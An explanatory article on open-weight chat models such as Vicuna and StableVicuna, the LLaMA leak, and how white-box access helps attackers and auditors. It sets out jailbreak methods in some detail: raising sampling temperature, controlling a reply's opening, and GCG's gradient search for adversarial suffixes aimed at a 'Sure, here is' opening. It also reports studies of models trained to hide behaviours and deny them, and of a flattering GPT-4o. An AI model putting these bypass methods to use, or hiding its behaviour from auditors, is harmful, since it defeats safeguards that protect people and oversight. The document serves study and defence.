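# Open-weight chat models such as Vicuna and StableVicuna, and what white-box access gives attackers

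## LLaMA, Vicuna and StableVicuna: what was released in 2023

Vicuna and StableVicuna are chatbots from the spring of 2023 that anyone can download and run on their own computer. LMSYS, a group of mostly American university researchers, built Vicuna from LLaMA, a language model that Meta had meant to share only with approved researchers. Stability AI and its partner CarperAI then trained Vicuna further to make StableVicuna. Such models are called open-weight because the download contains the numbers, or weights, that make up the model. Anyone with the weights can follow every calculation in the model, change it, and run it where its maker can't monitor it. This access is useful to scientists, but it also lets attackers prepare an attack on a downloaded model and then try it on a private one such as ChatGPT.

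### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model calculates which text is likely to come next. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model assigns a probability to every token that could follow, the software picks one, appends it and runs the calculation again, and so a sentence grows. The probability of a whole text is the product of those steps:

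p(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each x is a token, and the bar means "given what came before".

The weights are the billions of numbers used in this calculation. They start out arbitrary. A training program goes through an enormous collection of text and at each step shifts the weights slightly, so that the token that came next gets a higher probability. After training, the weights stay fixed. Together with a fairly short program, they determine everything the model does. They fit in ordinary files, so a model can leak like any other document.

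This first, expensive stage yields a base model, which is awkward to talk to because it only continues text. The independent researcher shawwn, who ran LLaMA in the first days after it leaked, compared it to the autocomplete in an email program. To learn about relativity, a user had to type "Simply put, the theory of relativity is" and let the model finish. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) includes an example in which a LLaMA model was asked for three ways that bond purchases by the US central bank affect daily life. The model produced a list that repeated "increasing the money supply" under each number.

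Fine-tuning continues the same kind of training on a much smaller, chosen set of examples. If the examples are conversations, an answer becomes the most likely continuation of a question, and the base model turns into something like a chatbot. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, usually comes next. People compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from their choices to score any answer, and the developer adjusts the chatbot's weights towards answers that score well. The Decoder's *Stability AI's new open-source chatbot uses ChatGPT's special sauce*, a news article from spring 2023, credits RLHF with making ChatGPT useful and keeping its output within social norms.

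Refusal training applies the same tools to requests the developer wants the model to decline, such as those for help with a crime. Either the fine-tuning examples contain polite refusals, or the raters prefer answers that refuse. The model learns a tendency to refuse, which is stored in the same weights as its grammar and facts, and the file has no separate part that checks requests.

A closed model stays on its owner's servers, and outsiders can only send it text and read the replies. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. "Open source", taken strictly, also requires the training data, the training code and a licence that lets people reuse them freely. The European Open Source AI Index, a project with Dutch research funding, grades models on fourteen such criteria. Its *Vicuna* entry lists public weights and training code, but LMSYS refused to publish the conversations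 it had trained the model on. LMSYS called Vicuna an open-source chatbot anyway, as did most people in 2023.

### LLaMA and its leak

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, with roughly 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights (hence names like LLaMA-13B). The accompanying paper, *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023), reports that the training data was all publicly available text, mostly web pages, with some code, Wikipedia, books and scientific papers. The two larger models were trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and the two smaller ones on a trillion. The models' efficiency impressed other researchers. LLaMA-13B beat OpenAI's GPT-3, a model more than ten times its size, on most benchmarks, and it ran on a single graphics processor.

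Training LLaMA-13B took 135,168 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100s, and training the 65B model took more than a million. Few universities could pay for that, but those that obtained the finished weights did not have to. The chatbots built on LLaMA in spring 2023 all depended on this saving.

LLaMA was a base model without refusal training. Touvron and colleagues gave each size of the model about 100,000 prompts from a toxicity benchmark and had an outside service score the continuations from 0 (harmless) to 1 (toxic). The average score was 0.106 for the smallest model and 0.128 for the largest. When they added an instruction to complete the sentence politely and respectfully, the largest model's average rose to 0.141. They warned that such tests were not enough to understand the risks.

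Meta's safeguards for LLaMA were restrictions on who could get the model and how they could use it. According to Meta AI's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), the company granted access case by case to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry, under a licence for noncommercial research. The stated purpose was "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse".

The arrangement lasted less than two weeks. A 4chan user posted a torrent, a file for peer-to-peer downloading, that gave access to the weights. According to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, this was the first time a major technology firm's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public. According to shawwn, who helped spread the model, the torrent also contained, apparently by accident, the download link Meta had issued to the leaker. shawwn found and publicized the link, and Meta disabled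 it within two hours. That night shawwn copied all the weights to a hosting service that charges nothing for downloads, which took an hour and a half, and announced the new address. shawwn assumed that thousands of people then downloaded LLaMA from there.

Meta sent takedown requests, and at least one copy on the code-sharing site GitHub went offline. The company did not deny the leak, and it defended how it shared models with researchers. But the files were still circulating, and as Guzman (2023) wrote on 8 March in *Meta’s large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I*, anyone could now download the model, tamper with it and deploy it as they liked.

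Hobbyists could run LLaMA without a laboratory by rounding each weight to four bits, which made the files much smaller and still produced sensible text. Willison recorded at the time, in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*, that by 13 March they had the 7B model working on a Google phone and on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, where it took ten seconds per token.

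### Alpaca: a chatbot for $600

Also on 13 March, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) at Stanford showed in *Alpaca* that LLaMA could be turned into an assistant cheaply. They started with 175 human-written pairs of instructions and answers. Using these as examples, they had text-davinci-003, one of OpenAI's closed models, generate more until they had 52,000, which cost less than $500. Fine-tuning LLaMA-7B on the result took three hours on eight processors and cost less than $100. Training one model to imitate another's outputs is called distillation.

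Five student members of the team then compared answers from Alpaca and text-davinci-003 without knowing which model had written which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89. The judges were evaluating their own team's model, and the team acknowledged that the test was limited in scale and variety. Still, the near-tie was surprising for a model that cost $600 to make, and other groups immediately copied the method.

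### Vicuna and the "90%" claim

LMSYS announced Vicuna-13B on 30 March. The Stanford group had paid for synthetic instructions, but LMSYS collected about 70,000 real conversations for free from ShareGPT, a website where people posted their exchanges with ChatGPT. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) describes some filtering of inappropriate or low-quality samples and a few changes to Alpaca's training code. One change let the model handle 2,048 tokens at a time instead of 512. Another trained the model to write only ChatGPT's side of each conversation.

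Training Vicuna-13B took one day on eight A100 chips and cost about $300, because it used discounted cloud machines that the provider can reclaim at any time. In March 2023, shawwn estimated that renting an A100 cost around $2 an hour. At that rate, training LLaMA-13B, the model Vicuna-13B is built on, would cost about $270,000.

The title of the Vicuna announcement included the claim "90% ChatGPT quality", with an asterisk leading to a note that the evaluation was "fun and non-scientific". The team used GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, to generate 80 questions in eight categories, including role-play and coding. They collected answers from five chatbots, put Vicuna's answer and one rival's into a single prompt, and asked GPT-4 to score each out of ten. The totals, out of a possible 800, were as follows:

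| Vicuna-13B's rival | Rival's total | Vicuna-13B's total |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | 513 | 694 |
| Alpaca-13B | 583 | 704 |
| Bard (Google's chatbot) | 664 | 655.5 |
| ChatGPT | 693 | 638 |

The claim comes from the last row, where 638 is 92% of 693. The other rows give reason to doubt that the percentage means much. Vicuna's own total varies by 66 points on the same 80 questions, depending on which model it was compared with. Plain LLaMA, which can barely hold a conversation, still gets 74% of Vicuna's total, so even poor answers score fairly high. GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answer as equal to or better than ChatGPT's on 45% of the questions.

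Zheng and colleagues, including members of the same team, soon examined GPT-4 as a judge more carefully. They gave it pairs of similar answers in both orders. Its verdict stayed the same in only 65% of cases, and when it changed, GPT-4 had mostly favoured whichever answer came first. On ten maths questions, each with the answers in both orders, it accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials, and in 3 of 20 when given a reference solution. GPT-4 still seems to have been a fair guide to which answers people like. Leaving out ties, it agreed with human experts in 85% of cases on MT-Bench, the team's new test of two-part questions, while the experts agreed with one another in 81%.

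A later version of Vicuna-13B, trained on 125,000 conversations, scored 6.39 out of 10 on MT-Bench, against 7.94 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that tests knowledge across many academic subjects, LLaMA-13B scored 47.0, Vicuna 52.1 and GPT-3.5 70.0, so fine-tuning closed only about five points of the 23-point gap between LLaMA and GPT-3.5.

Another Berkeley group, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), had already argued in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* that this was to be expected. They trained their own imitations of ChatGPT, partly on ShareGPT conversations, and had crowd workers compare the outputs with ChatGPT's. The workers rated about 70% of the imitations' outputs as equal or better. Yet on a test of factual questions, imitation training lowered the 13B model's accuracy from 20% to 15%, while ChatGPT scored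 31%. The training had instead made the answers more like ChatGPT's in style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, plain LLaMA also did so 13% of the time, and the most heavily trained imitation did so 81% of the time. Vicuna's own figures fit this account. A 7B version that LMSYS trained on only 3,000 conversations scored almost as high on MT-Bench as one trained on the full set (5.95 against 6.00) but ten points lower on MMLU.

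More important for security, Gudibande and colleagues also noticed that their models became less toxic the more ChatGPT output they trained on, because the models learned to decline requests as ChatGPT does. They did not test Vicuna, but its training data came from the same website and LMSYS reported no refusal training of its own, so it is reasonable to suppose that Vicuna learned to refuse in the same way. That would make it an interesting stand-in for ChatGPT in attack research.

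### StableVicuna

In the 6 March interview about the leak, the researcher shawwn predicted that some clever group would apply RLHF to LLaMA "within a year or so". This happened 53 days later, on 28 April, when Stability AI, known for the image generator Stable Diffusion, released StableVicuna and called it the first large-scale open-source chatbot with RLHF.

Stability AI describes three stages. The first fine-tuned Vicuna-13B further on 161,443 messages that volunteers had written for the OpenAssistant project, 437,605 prompts and answers from the GPT4All collection, and Alpaca's 52,000 examples. (Stability AI names GPT-3.5 Turbo as the source of the GPT4All answers. CarperAI names GPT-4, but GPT4All's own report, which CarperAI cites, has GPT-3.5-Turbo in its title, so Stability AI is probably right.) The second stage trained the reward model on 7,213 preference samples from OpenAssistant,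 160,800 human labels on helpfulness and harmlessness from the AI company Anthropic, and 348,718 preferences from a Stanford collection covering subjects from cooking to philosophy.

In the third stage an algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization adjusted the chatbot in small steps. In outline, such training looks for weights that make the following quantity large, on average, over the chatbot's own answers:

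reward(answer) − β · log [ p_new(answer) / p_old(answer) ]

The first term is the reward model's score. The second is a penalty that grows as the chatbot drifts from the stage-one version. A reward model only estimates what people like, so without the penalty, training tends to produce odd text that scores well but reads badly. CarperAI's *StableVicuna-13B*, the technical summary that accompanies the download, gives a starting value of 0.1 for β.

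StableVicuna went through RLHF itself, with preference data that explicitly covered harmlessness, whereas Vicuna had only learned to imitate the answers of a model trained with RLHF. This difference matters for anyone studying refusals.

### Deltas and licences

Meta's licence did not allow LMSYS to hand out LLaMA's weights, and a fine-tuned LLaMA is still mostly LLaMA. The group's answer was to publish a delta, the difference between the two models, weight by weight:

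delta = Vicuna − LLaMA, and so Vicuna = LLaMA + delta

LMSYS published the difference between Vicuna's weights and LLaMA's, so if a weight is 0.70 in LLaMA and 0.72 in Vicuna, the file holds 0.02. LMSYS's *Vicuna Model Card* warns that the file "cannot be used directly", and the documentation for FastChat, the group's software, says LMSYS released the weights this way to comply with the LLaMA licence. LMSYS opened the download page, *vicuna-13b-delta-v0* (2023), on 3 April, four days after announcing Vicuna. Stability AI and CarperAI released StableVicuna the same way, and the Stanford group eventually published Alpaca's weights as a "weight diff", according to a copy of its project page in dasarpai's *Stanford Alpaca*.

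Releasing the weights as a delta kept LMSYS and Stability AI within the terms of Meta's licence. Users were supposed to apply to Meta for LLaMA and then add the delta with a script. But the addition gives the same result with a leaked copy, and by April leaked copies were easy to find, so the delta did little to stop people who were unwilling to wait for Meta's permission. The European Open Source AI Index's *StableVicuna* entry describes the original weights as not openly available, though a leaked version "is in wide circulation".

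The licences restrained a similarly narrow group. All three chatbots were for non-commercial use only. Taori and colleagues gave three reasons for restricting Alpaca, which largely applied to Vicuna too: LLaMA's licence forbade commercial use, OpenAI's terms forbade using its outputs to build competing models, and the team had "not designed adequate safety measures". A company had to take the first two seriously because Meta or OpenAI could sue it. Someone running Vicuna at home had little to fear because nobody else could see how they used it. According to FastChat, Vicuna-13B fits, with some compression, on a single graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory, a size sold to video-game players.

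LMSYS later dropped the delta scheme and released complete weights for Vicuna v1.5, which it built on Meta's next model, Llama 2. LMSYS's *Vicuna Model Card* for v1.5 lists the Llama 2 community licence.

### What the makers said about safety

None of the three teams presented its model as safe. LMSYS wrote that Vicuna had "not been sufficiently optimized to guarantee safety" or to limit toxicity and bias, so it screened user input to its public demo with OpenAI's moderation service, which flags inappropriate text. That service runs on a server, separately from the model, and isn't included with the downloaded weights, so input isn't screened when someone runs Vicuna at home.

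Two weeks earlier, Taori and colleagues at Stanford had acknowledged that users could get around the safeguards in their Alpaca demo once the weights were out, or by training their own model with the published recipe. The demo had the same kind of filter, plus a watermark, a statistical pattern in the output that let others recognise the model's text. The group hoped these safeguards would at least set an example of good practice. It later closed the demo, citing hosting costs and inadequate content filters.

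StableVicuna's training included harmlessness data, but CarperAI stated that it had not studied how the fine-tuning affected the model's behaviour or toxicity, and referred readers to Meta's tests of plain LLaMA. Zheng and colleagues evaluated Vicuna more carefully, but they say that their paper "largely neglects safety". Thousands of people were running these models before anyone had published a measurement of how reliably the models refused harmful requests. The only safeguard released with the weights was whatever tendency to refuse the models had learned in training.

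### The successors of 2026

Vicuna is now mainly of historical interest, and the best open-weight models trail the strongest closed ones by months. Chinese model families with downloadable versions include Moonshot's Kimi, Alibaba's Qwen, GLM and DeepSeek. Their developers train their own base models and publish the complete weights, so users don't need leaked weights or a delta. Small versions have improved too. In November 2026, Willison was running Qwen 3.8 27B, which has about twice as many weights as Vicuna-13B, on a laptop.

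## What holding the weights lets an attacker do

A ChatGPT user can only send prompts and read the replies. Someone who has downloaded Vicuna, or one of its 2026 successors, can also compute directly with the model's weights. Studies of attacks on language models classify attackers by their access, because an attack that is easy with one kind of access may be infeasible with another.

### Levels of access

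An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs. White-box access gives the attacker the whole model, so they can read its weights and its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between input and answer. They can also calculate gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the output. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) took the terms "black-box" and "white-box" from software testing, along with "grey-box" for access to only some of the internal information.

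A service that reports each token's probability along with its text gives grey-box access. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), outsiders can analyse these probabilities to work out a closed model's size and parts of its architecture.

Fine-tuning services fall between open and closed access. A customer uploads examples, the company trains a private copy of its model on them, and the customer uses the result without holding the weights. OpenAI, for example, offered this for GPT-3.5. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that several published demonstrations of fine-tuning undoing a model's safeguards used such services rather than downloaded weights. A closed model can therefore share some of an open model's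 weaknesses if its owner offers fine-tuning, though the owner can still check the uploaded examples and withdraw the service.

A "no-box" attacker is at the other extreme and gets no response from the target while preparing the attack, not even a refusal. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Zhe and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for someone who attacks a company's private model without being able to try it first.

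These labels describe an attacker's access to one model. The same person can have white-box access to Vicuna, black-box access to ChatGPT and no-box access to a bank's internal assistant. White-box access doesn't include the training data, which LMSYS kept private for Vicuna.

### What the download adds

| The download gives | What this makes possible | Control of a hosted service that it removes |
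|---|---|---|
| Gradients | A directed search for inputs that produce a chosen output | Secrecy of the weights, which limits outsiders to trial and error |
| Exact output probabilities | Measuring very rare outputs without waiting for them to appear | The owner's choice to hide the probabilities |
| Internal activations | Reading information that the model holds but doesn't write; altering the calculation as it runs | Secrecy of the calculation |
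| The system prompt and sampling settings | Replacing the operator's standing instructions; changing how the software picks tokens | Fixed instructions and settings |
| Unlimited, unlogged queries | Repeating a request until it works; practising in private | Identity checks, rate limits, misuse monitoring, account bans |
| The power to change the model | Fine-tuning for any purpose, including the removal of refusals | The owner's control over which version people use |
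| A permanent copy | Running a flawed version indefinitely | Patches, rollback, withdrawal |

An attacker who runs a downloaded model also avoids the filters around a hosted one, such as the moderation service on LMSYS's Vicuna demo. A developer can publish a filter with the weights, but users don't have to run it.

Of the items in the table, gradients matter most for the history of Vicuna, because they let an attacker use calculation to search for a successful attack. The attacker picks a quantity, such as the probability that the reply starts by agreeing, and one backward pass through the model computes how every part of the input affects it. Without the weights, an attacker has to estimate these effects from many queries. For this reason, Casper, Ezell and colleagues describe a number of black-box attacks as slow imitations of white-box ones.

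Unlimited queries are effective by themselves. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, put 179 plainly harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, to recent open models. As a baseline, they asked each question 115 times without any trick. An updated version of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests. Someone who did this through a company's service would probably lose the account. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, note that a host can authenticate users, limit their rate of requests, watch for misuse and block them at any time.

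Large models are expensive to run at home. Solaiman and colleagues calculated that Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model at the time, needs at least eight Nvidia H100 processors even when compressed, which cost about $200,000 before servers are included. DeepSeek v3 needs about $256,000 worth of processors. Renting machines is cheaper for occasional use, and small models run on an ordinary computer. Cost therefore restricts private use of the strongest open models more than use of models like Vicuna.

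A developer can recall a closed model but not published weights, as two OpenAI releases compared by Casper, O'Brien and colleagues show. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Later that year it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people were soon downloading more than three million times a month. If that model turned out to have a similar fault, OpenAI could publish a corrected version but couldn't make anyone switch to it. Websites that host model files can delete them, which deters casual users, but deletions did little to stop the spread of LLaMA.

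### Settings that weaken refusals

A person running a model locally also decides how the software picks each token. The main setting is the temperature, T. If the model gives a token the probability p, the software picks it with a probability proportional to

p^(1/T)

At a temperature (T) of 1, the software samples from the model's own probabilities. As T approaches zero, it always picks the most likely token (greedy decoding). Higher temperatures make the probabilities more even. Suppose a model is 95% likely to open its reply with a refusal and 5% likely to open with a compliant answer. Raising T to 2 increases the chance of a compliant opening to about 19% without changing the model.

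Huang and colleagues showed in 2023 that changing decoding settings such as temperature was enough to make open models answer many harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. Newer models resist this fairly well. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), Howard, Su and colleagues gave 2,650 prompts to seven open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. They took the prompts each model refused under greedy decoding and sampled ten new replies to each at a temperature of 2. On average, 91.9% of the new replies were still refusals, with results ranging from 84% to 98%.

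An attacker who keeps retrying does better than this average suggests, because one answer is enough. For between 14.5% and 38% of the refused prompts, at least one of the ten replies was coherent and did not refuse. If every prompt were equally likely to be refused, an average refusal rate of 91.9% would mean that 57% of them got at least one reply that didn't refuse in ten tries. The observed figures are lower, partly because some of the replies that didn't refuse were gibberish and probably also because such replies were concentrated on certain prompts. A reply that doesn't refuse may also be useless to a criminal, and some of the refused prompts were harmless to begin with.

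*Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the same tendency in models with extra safety training. Attacks succeeded more often as sampling became more random, and on one set of difficult jailbreaks the success rate rose sharply once the temperature passed 0.8.

Howard and colleagues also built a defence that first checks whether the model would refuse under greedy decoding and, if so, returns that refusal. This raised the share of preserved refusals to 98.3% with hardly any delay. The check is a sensible addition to a hosted service, where customers can often set the temperature themselves, but someone with the weights can run the model without it.

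An attacker can do far more damage by controlling how a reply begins than by changing the temperature. Struppek and colleagues found that this control drew harmful answers from all 50 open models they tested, often for more than 95% of requests. They counted a request as a success if any one of more than a hundred tries worked, which favors the attacker, and they relied on other AI models to judge the answers. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *On the Safety of Open-Sourced Large Language Models*, had already tried a related kind of control on four open models. A 7B version of Vicuna gave harmful answers to 91% of 520 requests. Several companies also let users of their closed models control the start of a reply, so the gap between open and closed models in this respect depends on what the host offers.

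### Recovering text from the training data

Training raises the probability of the text that a model sees, sometimes enough that the model can recite a passage. Exact output probabilities make it possible to measure this. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tests passages of 100 tokens by giving a model the first 50 and multiplying the probabilities of each of the next 50. The product is the chance that the model writes those 50 tokens exactly, and it is normally tiny. Even a model that gave each correct token a 90% chance would reproduce all 50 only 0.5% of the time. The paper therefore counts a passage as extractable if the probability is at least 0.1%.

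With the weights, an attacker can test a passage in a single run of the model. An outsider who sees only the output text would have to query the model about a thousand times, on average, before it produced a passage at that threshold. *The Great Gatsby* contains about 27,000 of the overlapping passages the team tested, so checking the whole novel could take about 27 million queries.

Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers had used for training. Most of the models had memorised little of most of the books. But 91% of the first *Harry Potter* book lies in passages that Llama 3.1 70B reproduces with a probability of at least 1%, and 43% lies in passages it reproduces with a probability of at least 50%. Given the first few words of the first chapter, the model wrote out nearly the whole book. It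 had also memorised almost all of George Orwell's *1984*. Less than 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the writers who sued Meta, could be extracted from any of the models at the 1% threshold.

The original LLaMA also memorised text, though to a lesser degree. At the 1% level, about a quarter of the *Harry Potter* book was extractable from LLaMA-65B, and every size of LLaMA had memorised an example quotation from *The Great Gatsby*.

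The measurement looks sound, because when the researchers tried it on books published after the Llama models' training, it picked up only copyright notices and popular quotations. Their sample is weaker evidence of how common memorisation is, since they chose half of the books by hand and deliberately included famous ones. An average, on the other hand, would make memorisation seem too rare, because Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3.

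An attacker can calculate the probability of a passage only if they already have the passage, so the method is more useful to an author checking whether a model contains a certain book than to someone trying to steal text. But the *Harry Potter* experiment needed only an opening line, and if a model had memorised private records, an attacker could presumably extract them in the same way. Developers who have published the weights cannot screen the output for such text as a hosted service can.

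### Three different targets

The simplest target is the downloaded model itself. Someone who wants instructions for a crime can attack their own copy of Vicuna or change its weights until it stops refusing. Nobody monitors these attempts, and the attack doesn't have to work on any other model. The main limit on the harm is then the model's knowledge, which was modest in Vicuna's case.

An attacker may instead use the downloaded model as a surrogate, preparing an input on it and then trying that input on a closed model such as ChatGPT. This works only if the attack transfers, meaning that the input also fools the closed model, which may have filters and monitoring as well. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) consider this a real risk of open release in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts. They write that malicious actors may be able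 to use open-weight models to find vulnerabilities in similar closed ones, though they don't claim that every open model would work. Such flaws are harder to find, they write, by running the closed models alone, because providers control and monitor their use. In early 2024, Casper, Ezell and colleagues counted attacks transferred from open models among the most effective against GPT-4 and Claude 2.

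Attackers can also target products that other companies have built on an open model. A firm might fine-tune Llama to answer customers' questions and keep the resulting weights private. Tan and colleagues assume an attacker who knows which public model the firm started from and has full access to that model, but can't test attacks on the product in advance. If fine-tuning leaves the public model's weaknesses in place, one attack could work on many products, including ones that don't exist yet. Bengio and colleagues warn that developers who build on an open model inherit its flaws. The original developer can't fix those products remotely.

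Interpreting a published success rate requires knowing which models were attacked. The 95% that Struppek and colleagues report applies to models they ran under conditions they chose. It doesn't show how often an attack prepared on one of those models would work on ChatGPT.

### The same access for auditors

Safety testers want gradients and activations for much the same reasons attackers do. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue that audits of AI systems, meaning structured outside checks for risks, need more than a chat window. An auditor who can only query a model can show that a failure exists, but can't rule out other failures, however many good answers the model gives. The auditor also can't tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter in front of it. And a developer who knows the test questions can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying problem.

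One example is sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An auditor might worry that a model answers differently once a user mentions being conservative or liberal. Through a chat window, the auditor can compare sample answers, but access to the activations also allows a test of whether the user's politics are detectable inside the model. If they aren't, that is much stronger evidence than sample answers that the model will not tailor its responses to the user's politics.

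Some later experiments support the argument. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) describes an audit that altered a model's activations and often found substantial bias where comparing inputs and outputs showed little. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports an experiment on models trained to secretly favour a particular party. Five black-box techniques never detected the loyalty unless the auditors knew whom the model favoured, even when they knew what triggered the behaviour. This shows a weakness of black-box auditing, but not that white-box tools would have succeeded.

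In a larger comparison, white-box tools helped less than the best black-box tool. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, fine-tuned 56 copies of Llama 3.3 70B to have hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation, and to deny them when asked. The models covered 14 behaviours. An AI agent investigated each model with different sets of tools and made ten guesses. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best black-box tool. White-box tools raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions, but made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations.

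So the case for white-box audits is weaker in practice than in principle, at least with the tools of early 2026. But AuditBench gives little support for auditing through a chat website instead. Its best tool fed the model raw text without chat formatting, which a typical chat website does not allow, and the researchers needed Llama's weights to create the test models.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum an audit needs, because it shows how the system behaves and carries fewer risks than deeper access. Auditors of closed models rarely get much more. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls outside access to the internals of leading models "currently highly limited". Time is also short. According to Charnock and colleagues, two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude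 Sonnet 4.5. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies are asked to give evaluators "appropriate" access, but the code doesn't define the term.

A company could let auditors do white-box work without giving its weights away. Casper, Ezell and colleagues propose remote interfaces that run an auditor's calculations on the company's servers, or secure rooms on its premises, as in nuclear inspections. Either way, the company decides who gets access. Outside researchers needed no such permission to study DeepSeek-R1, and Casper, O'Brien and colleagues credit the release of its weights with enabling independent safety research on a model close to the best of its time.

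## Searching for adversarial prompts with gradients

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. People wrote the early ones by hand, for instance by telling ChatGPT that they were studying harmful language and needed examples of it. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) automated this with a method called Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG. GCG adds a short string of tokens, called an adversarial suffix, to the end of a request and uses an open model's gradients to improve the string until the model complies. Most later attacks of this kind build on GCG.

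### Why text is harder to attack than images

For about ten years, researchers had been fooling image-recognition software with small changes to pictures. An image is a grid of numbers, so a gradient shows which way to change each pixel, and many changes too small to see can add up to a wrong label. Text can't be changed in such small steps, because each token is one entry in a fixed list and there is nothing halfway between "cat" and "dog". Trying every string isn't feasible either, since LLaMA's list has 32,000 entries and 20 tokens can form about 10⁹⁰ different strings.

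In June 2023, existing automatic text attacks mostly failed on chatbots. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr et al., 2023) tested two of the best, ARCA and GBDA. Each attack could fill in 30 tokens of the user's message and had to make the model produce a particular toxic phrase. ARCA succeeded in up to 84% of cases on GPT-2, an old model without any safety training. On Vicuna, ARCA succeeded in at most 8% of cases and GBDA in at most 1%.

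This could have meant that Vicuna was robust or that the attacks were weak. To find out, the team tested the attacks on problems known to have a solution. They first used brute force to find inputs that made GPT-2 produce a very unlikely token, then tested whether each attack could find such an input. ARCA solved 11% of these problems and GBDA 3%. Even with ten times as many tokens to work with, ARCA solved only 31%. The attacks were therefore too weak to show whether Vicuna was robust.

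Carlini and colleagues also attacked chatbots that accept pictures, including one built on Vicuna, and succeeded every time. They conjectured that a better search method would do the same with text alone. The GCG paper, which two of them, Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr, co-wrote, confirmed the conjecture a month later.

### HotFlip and AutoPrompt

GCG's use of gradients goes back to Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*. A model receives each token as a list of zeros with a single one, whose place in the list shows which token it is. Replacing token a with token b moves the one to a different place. Real inputs contain only zeros and ones, but the model's arithmetic works just as well with fractions, so it is possible to calculate a gradient for every place in the list. This gives an estimate of what a replacement would do:

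change in loss ≈ g_b − g_a

The loss is the number the attacker wants to change, and g_a and g_b are the gradient's values for the two tokens. One forward and one backward pass through the model give an estimate of how much every possible replacement at every position would change the loss.

Ebrahimi and colleagues used gradients to fool a program that sorted news articles by topic, and changing about 4% of the characters was usually enough. Changing whole words was harder, because an altered film review has to keep its meaning for a different classification to count as a mistake. Under that restriction, they found only 41 examples, 2% of the reviews they tried. An attack on a chatbot has no such restriction, since the added text can be nonsense. Zou and colleagues suspect that the older focus on preserving meaning is partly why nobody had built something like GCG earlier.

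The estimated effect of swapping a token is often wrong, because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change and a swap is a large one. *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) therefore used the estimates only to make a shortlist. The method picked one position in the prompt, ran the model with each of the replacements that had the best estimates, and kept the one that worked best. Its purpose was to find out what language models know, not to attack them. In one test, it searched for words that would help the model RoBERTa judge whether a film review was positive. The words it found didn't form a sentence, but RoBERTa was right 91% of the time with them, compared with 85% with a prompt written by a person.

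GCG changes AutoPrompt's procedure by testing replacements at all positions of the suffix, rather than at one position chosen in advance, and keeping the best one overall.

### The objective

GCG looks for the suffix that makes the following number as small as possible:

loss = −log p(agreeing opening | request + suffix)

The agreeing opening is a phrase such as "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request. The logarithm turns the product of the opening's token probabilities into a sum. The loss is 9.2 if the model would give this opening once in 10,000 replies, and 0.1 if it would give it nine times out of ten. Because the attacker knows the opening's wording, a single run of the model yields the probabilities of all the opening's tokens.

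The attacker searches for a suffix that makes the model begin its answer with "sure" and a restatement of the request, which keeps the answer on the subject. Zou and colleagues point out that if the target were only the word "sure", a suffix could produce it by telling the model to forget the request and tell a joke. Targeting a complete harmful answer would require the attacker to write one first, and would exclude other answers that would serve as well.

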